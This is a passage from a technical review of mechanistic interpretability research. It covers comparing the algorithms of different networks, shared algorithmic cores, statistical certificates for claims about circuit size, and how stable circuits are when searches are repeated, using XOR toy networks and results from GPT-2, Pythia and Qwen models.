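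Such scores may well not carry over to ordinary models. The training penalty removes the backup components and parallel routes that make circuits in language models ambiguous. Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks also assume a single correct circuit, so a method could lose points for finding another that works equally well. The tasks must also be simple enough to write as short programs. Even then, Tan and colleagues could use only 8 of 30 additional candidates, because the others failed a check after retraining. They limit their conclusions to this setting and note that no established method yields a unique correct circuit for a real transformer. Failure on a compiled network is therefore more informative than success, since a method that can't find a known circuit under these favorable conditions is unlikely to do better in a language model.

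### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If many explanations fit a network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks share an algorithm than to say what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They approximate this by comparing sets of variants:

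1. For each network, change components that its behavior doesn't depend on, to make variants that should keep the same algorithm.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first network's variants are closer to each other than to the second's. The distance is the error when a linear regression predicts one network's activations from the other's, in both directions.
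3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with many variants.

If p1 and p2 are the shares of comparisons in which variants are closer to their own kind, the score is

congruity = 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|

If the two sets are indistinguishable, both shares are about one half and the score is 1. If variants are always closer to their own kind, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on compiled networks that checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list first, and one of these then checked whether odd and even numbers alternated. The other two looked for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking for repeats. They trained 100 variants of each algorithm, with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048.

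Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two groups. At 0.43, variants were closer to others of the same algorithm in roughly 79 percent of comparisons, so the method could often tell even the sorting algorithms apart.

#### Why a set can succeed where one comparison fails

A single similarity score doesn't separate differences in the algorithm from differences that don't matter. Variants of a network that use the same algorithm show how much its activity can change without a change in algorithm. We can then judge the difference between two networks against that amount of change.

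Networks C and D, for instance, have identical activations, so comparing them directly shows no difference. But if we silence the idle units in each, C is left with A's hidden activity and D is left with B's. A linear regression from one to the other then explains only a third of the variance.

To make these variants, however, we had to know which units were idle, which is hard to determine in a language model. Sun and Toneva look for components that can be removed individually without affecting behavior, but every hidden unit meets that condition in the version of C with two working circuits. The same problem may arise in GPT-2, where Chen and colleagues found rival circuits.

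This makes the results for real models less certain than those for compiled ones. On the indirect-object task, scores were high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and low between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply their explanation to Pythia-2.8B. But two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest possible reasons.

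They also prove that comparing two networks' algorithms requires a fixed level of detail. If we can describe each network at any level, any two networks with the same outputs have matching descriptions, so sharing an algorithm means only that they behave alike.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes calculating the similarity of two networks from their weights, so that the result doesn't depend on a choice of inputs. The method applies to a special class of models built from tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers).

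### Cores shared by separately trained networks

Another approach is to look for what stays the same when training produces different circuits. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searches for a small set of directions in a layer that both vary with the input and affect the output. Let each row of H contain the layer's activations for one input, minus their averages, and let J contain the gradients of the outputs with respect to the activations. The method factors their product:

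HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The largest values in Σ correspond to the combinations with the most activity and influence. Mapping the corresponding columns of U back through Hᵀ gives the directions of the *algorithmic core*. Schiffman then tests whether the model still works with only the core, whether it fails without the core, and, in some tasks, whether flipping the core reverses the answer.

We can do this for networks C and D if we use the output unit's sum as the output. Both have the same core, a single direction along which all four hidden units increase equally. These are the output unit's sums after each test:

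| Test | C, XOR = 1 | C, XOR = 0 | D, XOR = 1 | D, XOR = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep only the core | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the core | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip the core | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The thresholds are 1.5 for C and 0.5 for D. The core therefore passes every test in both networks, even though they use different units. The core carries the answer to XOR, which any network that solves the task must represent somewhere. So a shared core can show that two networks compute the same result without showing that they compute it in the same way.

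Schiffman found that three small transformers trained to predict a random process with four states shared internal structure as well as an answer. Each had a three-dimensional core within a 64-dimensional layer. The cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but their activity correlated at about 0.99 after a suitable change of coordinates. A linear rule fitted inside each core also recovered the main numerical properties of the random process.

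Three transformers trained on addition modulo 53 all developed cores that represented addition as rotation, though with different frequencies. During further training that favored small weights, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. About the same number of dimensions was still sufficient for the task, but many more had to be removed to make the networks fail. A network can thus become more redundant after it has learned a task.

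Schiffman also tested six language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. In one example, flipping this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The models' positions along these directions were also correlated, at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. This is good evidence for a shared variable that affects the output, but as with the XOR core, it shows little about how the models determine the number of the subject.

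The indirect-object task provides better evidence of a shared step. A core at the end of the sentence could control the answer, but removing it left the behavior largely intact. Schiffman therefore extracted cores at both the repeated name and the end of the sentence. Removing both brought performance close to chance, and flipping either one reversed the answer. A linear rule fitted to ordinary runs predicted how changing the core at the repeated name would affect the core at the end of the sentence. When transferred from one model to another, this rule explained an average of 60 percent of the response at the end of the sentence, compared with 77 percent for a rule fitted to the model being tested.

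## How many interventions it takes to establish a claim

An XOR network has only four possible inputs, so we can run all 16 possible swaps and be certain of the result. Nobody can run a language model on every prompt, so researchers test an explanation on a sample, and a false explanation can pass by luck. He and colleagues worked out how many interventions it takes to keep that risk below a chosen level, and when no number is enough.

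### Claims, certificates and information distance

A *claim* here is a statement that some quantity describing a network's mechanism exceeds a threshold, such as "swapping these three attention heads changes the answer on more than 90 percent of prompts". A *certificate* is a rule for when to stop the experiment and assert the claim. Its error level α is the highest probability that an experimenter following the rule will ever assert a false claim. This limit must hold for every possible mechanism, however long the experiment runs and however often the experimenter checks the results.

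The cost depends on how easily the experiment can tell the network from one for which the claim is false. Suppose an outcome has probability p in the true network and q in the other. Seeing that outcome gives ln(p/q) units of evidence, called nats, for the true network. The *information distance* D* is the average evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, with the best mix of interventions:

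D* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σ w_a KL_a(θ, θ′)]

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, w_a is the share of trials that use intervention a, and KL_a is the average of ln(p/q) for that intervention.

To keep the error level at α, the evidence has to reach odds of about 1/α to 1, which is ln(1/α) nats. A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually therefore needs an average of at least

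ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01 nats, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 interventions. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α gets smaller.

For a set of heads with a true success rate of μ and a threshold of τ, the distance is

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

A distance of 0.01 nats is roughly that of a set that succeeds 94 percent of the time when the claim is "more than 90 percent". This table shows what happens as the true rate gets closer to 90 percent. The last column comes from tests on a small recurrent network, where the certificate also had to find the best of 42 candidate sets:

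| True success rate | Minimum average number of interventions | Median number needed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive to establish.

### When behavior gives no evidence

If D* is zero, more trials don't help. D* is zero when someone trying to show that a network is C and not D can only feed in bits and record activations. Forcing the OR unit to 0 on the input (1, 0) makes D* positive, even if a faulty meter reports the wrong output 40 percent of the time. With that meter, each trial gives 0.08 nats, and it takes at least 37 trials on average to establish that the network is C.

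He et al. give the example of the pair of networks that behave alike at the moment of response, one recurrent and the other a one-way chain. The two differ in *integrated information*, which measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states disappears when we cut the system into parts in the least damaging way. One theory identifies integrated information with consciousness.

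The recurrent network has four noisy units. Each computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and gets this right 78 to 85 percent of the time. The input is unit 1's starting value, and the output is its value two steps later. The starting value of each other unit reaches the output by two routes and cancels, because the XOR of a bit with itself is 0. Unit 1's starting value arrives by three routes, so one copy is left. With the noise, the output matches the input 57.8 percent of the time.

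The chain copies its first unit to its second and its second to its third, and each copy is right 69.7 percent of the time. Its output, the third unit, also matches the input 57.8 percent of the time. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. Nothing feeds into the chain's first unit, so cutting off input to it from the other units changes nothing.

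D* is therefore zero for someone who can only choose the input and observe the output two steps later. Someone who records all four units instead reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about four trials. Even if only one unit of such a network goes unrecorded, mechanisms whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical data.

Whether the two networks match also depends on the delay. After one step, with the chain's second unit as its output, the two outputs' probabilities of being on can differ by 48 percentage points. He et al. prove that for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward network that matches it, but they don't give a single feed-forward network that matches it at every delay. The example therefore shows only that one kind of behavioral test can be useless.

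### Equally accurate networks with circuits of different sizes

He et al. define a circuit's size as the smallest number of components whose activations carry the answer when swapped in from another input. The swap must succeed in more than a chosen share of cases, usually 90 percent.

Thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, were trained to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd, a task that extends XOR to longer inputs. All 30 were 100 percent accurate. At the 90 percent threshold, 10 networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four.

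In the ten Pythia-160m runs, which had similar accuracy at naming the indirect object, the smallest sets ranged from one head to five. Some of this variation depends on the threshold, since lowering it to 85 percent would increase the number of one-head runs from two to four. But the success rate of the best single head, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also differed widely. It was 99.4 percent of prompts in one run and 23.6 percent in another. The size also depends on the task. The smallest sets found had two to four heads for choosing between "is" and "are", and at least 12 for continuing a repeated sequence of random words.

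Circuit size also changed within a single run. In the original Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest set of heads found changed size 12 times between successive checkpoints and grew from one head to five.

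However, a change in circuit size doesn't always mean that the model has reorganized. He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints, across all runs and tasks, whose accuracy differed by less than two points. At the 90 percent threshold, the circuit size changed in 66 of them, but the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21. In a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, the success rate of the best pair of heads fell from 95.8 percent to 93.7 and later rose to 96.3. With a threshold of 95 percent, the circuit size therefore went from two to three and back to two.

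Cases close to the threshold also need the most interventions. In the original Pythia run, the minimum number of interventions needed to establish the measured circuit size varied 38-fold between checkpoints. Among 1,199 true claims about the ten runs, the 1 percent that needed the most interventions accounted for 54 percent of the total minimum. A researcher auditing many models should therefore expect a few of them to take up most of the interventions.

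### Finding one set and ruling out the others

"The circuit has three heads" means that some set of three heads suffices and that no smaller set does. A researcher can establish the first claim by finding one set that works, but establishing the second requires ruling out every individual head and every pair. The minimum number of interventions for the second claim is the sum of the numbers needed to rule out each one.

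He and colleagues tested both claims on three Qwen2.5 models that complete sentences like "The capital of France is". All three are at least 99.9 percent accurate. These are the numbers of interventions they needed at the 90 percent threshold:

| Model size (parameters) | Circuit size | To show that some set of this size suffices | To rule out all single heads | To rule out all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
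| 0.5 billion | 3 heads | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| 1.5 billion | 2 heads | 132 | 800 | Not needed |
| 3 billion | 3 heads | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

Ruling out each of the 165,600 pairs of heads in the 3-billion-parameter model took about two interventions. Two are enough for most pairs because a pair with a true success rate of 90 percent would fail twice in a row only 1 percent of the time.

Testing many pairs does not weaken the guarantee against wrongly certifying that no pair suffices. If some pair does suffice, the certificate can be issued only if that pair is wrongly dismissed, and the probability of this is at most α.

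Claims that some set suffices need protection against luck, because one of many candidates may look good by chance. He et al. keep a running evidence score for each candidate. If no candidate exceeds the threshold for sufficiency, each score has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average. The average then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so they certify the claim if it reaches 20. The number of interventions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

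Multiplying the scores is also valid, but in six GPT-2 models it took 5 to 143 times as many interventions as averaging them, because it requires enough interventions to estimate every candidate's success rate. A standard correction for testing many candidates needed 0.7 to 1.5 times as many interventions as the new certificate. Most of the saving therefore comes from testing only the claim itself, which existing statistical methods can do almost as well.

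### Small samples and live tests

Researchers usually measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. In the six GPT-2 models, when the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts still exceeded it 38 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this fell to 16 percent.

Sampling error alone can produce a rate like 38 percent. A set with a true success rate of 89.5 percent will score above 90 percent on about 39 percent of random samples of 100 prompts. Few people would care about a half-point shortfall, so the 38 percent figure is better evidence about claims close to a threshold than about circuit research in general.

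More worryingly, estimates from prompts that researchers have already used to choose a circuit can support false claims about it. In the ten Pythia runs, the search's own estimates, based on 256 prompts, supported 151 of 855 false claims, or 18 percent. The certificate supported false claims in 0.1 percent of its audits.

He and colleagues then tried the method on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each task, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. Before the main test, they recorded each claim, its candidate sets and how many interventions they predicted it would take. Each intervention used a newly drawn pair of prompts.

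Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, with between 32 and 45,329 interventions each. The number fell within the predicted 80 percent range for 89 percent of the certified claims, so a pilot study can give a good estimate of how many interventions a claim will need. All 220 sets also exceeded their thresholds on a separate sample. The other three claims were that sets in the smallest model succeed more than 98 percent of the time, and those sets succeeded 98.04 to 98.10 percent of the time. At a true rate of 98.04 percent, certification takes at least about 730,000 interventions on average, above the limit of 200,000.

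He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot study already supported, so the high share of certified claims doesn't mean that most circuit claims are true. Finding the candidates took about 8 million interventions, compared with 335,000 to certify them, although each intervention in the search took less computation because it reused saved activations.

### What a certificate covers

A certified circuit size doesn't identify an algorithm. One test on the XOR networks finds the smallest set of units whose swap produces the source input's answer in more than 90 percent of the 16 swaps. This set is the OR and NAND units in C and the other two units in D, so the test locates the computation. But A and B get the same scores even though they check different conditions. The smallest set has two units in both networks, and in both a single unit succeeds in 11 of the 16 swaps.

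The result also depends on where and how researchers intervene. He et al. swapped heads only at the last token of the prompt, which leaves out heads that act at earlier tokens, such as those that detect the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set was three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested a different set of three heads on the same task in GPT-2 small, the name movers themselves. Using 110 samples, it showed with 95 percent confidence that, after patching, these heads restored on average at least 90 percent of the original logit difference. The two results are compatible because the questions were different, but someone who read only "three heads carry the answer" could easily think that both results were about the same heads.

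Asiaee's method produces a confidence interval that stays valid however often the researcher looks at the results, but only for a circuit that someone has already proposed. The result comes with an explicit description of the interventions it covers. The choice of interventions made a large difference in an experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being replaced in a random swap, the simplified version and the original agreed 99 percent of the time. At 50 percent, they agreed only 69 percent of the time. Asiaee notes that the method measures a chosen quantity reliably but doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

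The values researchers substitute for the other components' outputs can matter just as much. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether 67 named heads were enough by replacing every other head's output at one position. When the replacements were averages from natural text, the model went from favoring the right answer by 1.13 nats to disfavoring it by about 0.8 to 0.9 nats. The circuit would fail a certificate based on this replacement, but the paper stresses that the choice of replacement makes a large difference.

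Changing the prompts can have a similar effect. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on indirect-object prompts with added filler had a faithfulness score of 0.33 on ordinary two-person prompts and −0.18 on prompts with three people. It scored only 0.18 on the kind of prompt used to find it, so these results are weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. They still show that a score from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

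### Testing the search as well as the circuit

Some statistical tests require much less than a certificate does. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This rules out the possibility that any set of that size would suffice, but the comparison isn't demanding, because most random sets leave out something essential.

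A better comparison takes the search into account. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats its entire selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable. This shows how good a result the search can produce by chance. The paper notes that passing this test doesn't show that a set of heads is minimal or unique. Earlier tests by Shi and colleagues (2024) check whether a circuit is minimal and whether it preserves the model's behavior, but they take the circuit as fixed.

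None of these methods is standard yet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, says researchers don't agree on how to judge whether an explanation of a network is complete, minimal or generalizable. It suggests that statisticians could develop corrections for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat a search. It resampled the prompts 100 times and calculated the overlap between the resulting circuits, meaning the number of connections two circuits shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, below the 0.8 that the paper tentatively suggests as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In one Llama model, a circuit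 found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

The fast approximations that searches use cause only part of this instability. When the researchers calculated the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect of a typical connection still varied between prompts by about half its average size. Better estimates and more prompts could make the circuits more stable, but they would not help if several circuits work equally well. The researchers note that instability alone can't show whether the cause is imprecise estimation or the existence of several equally good circuits.
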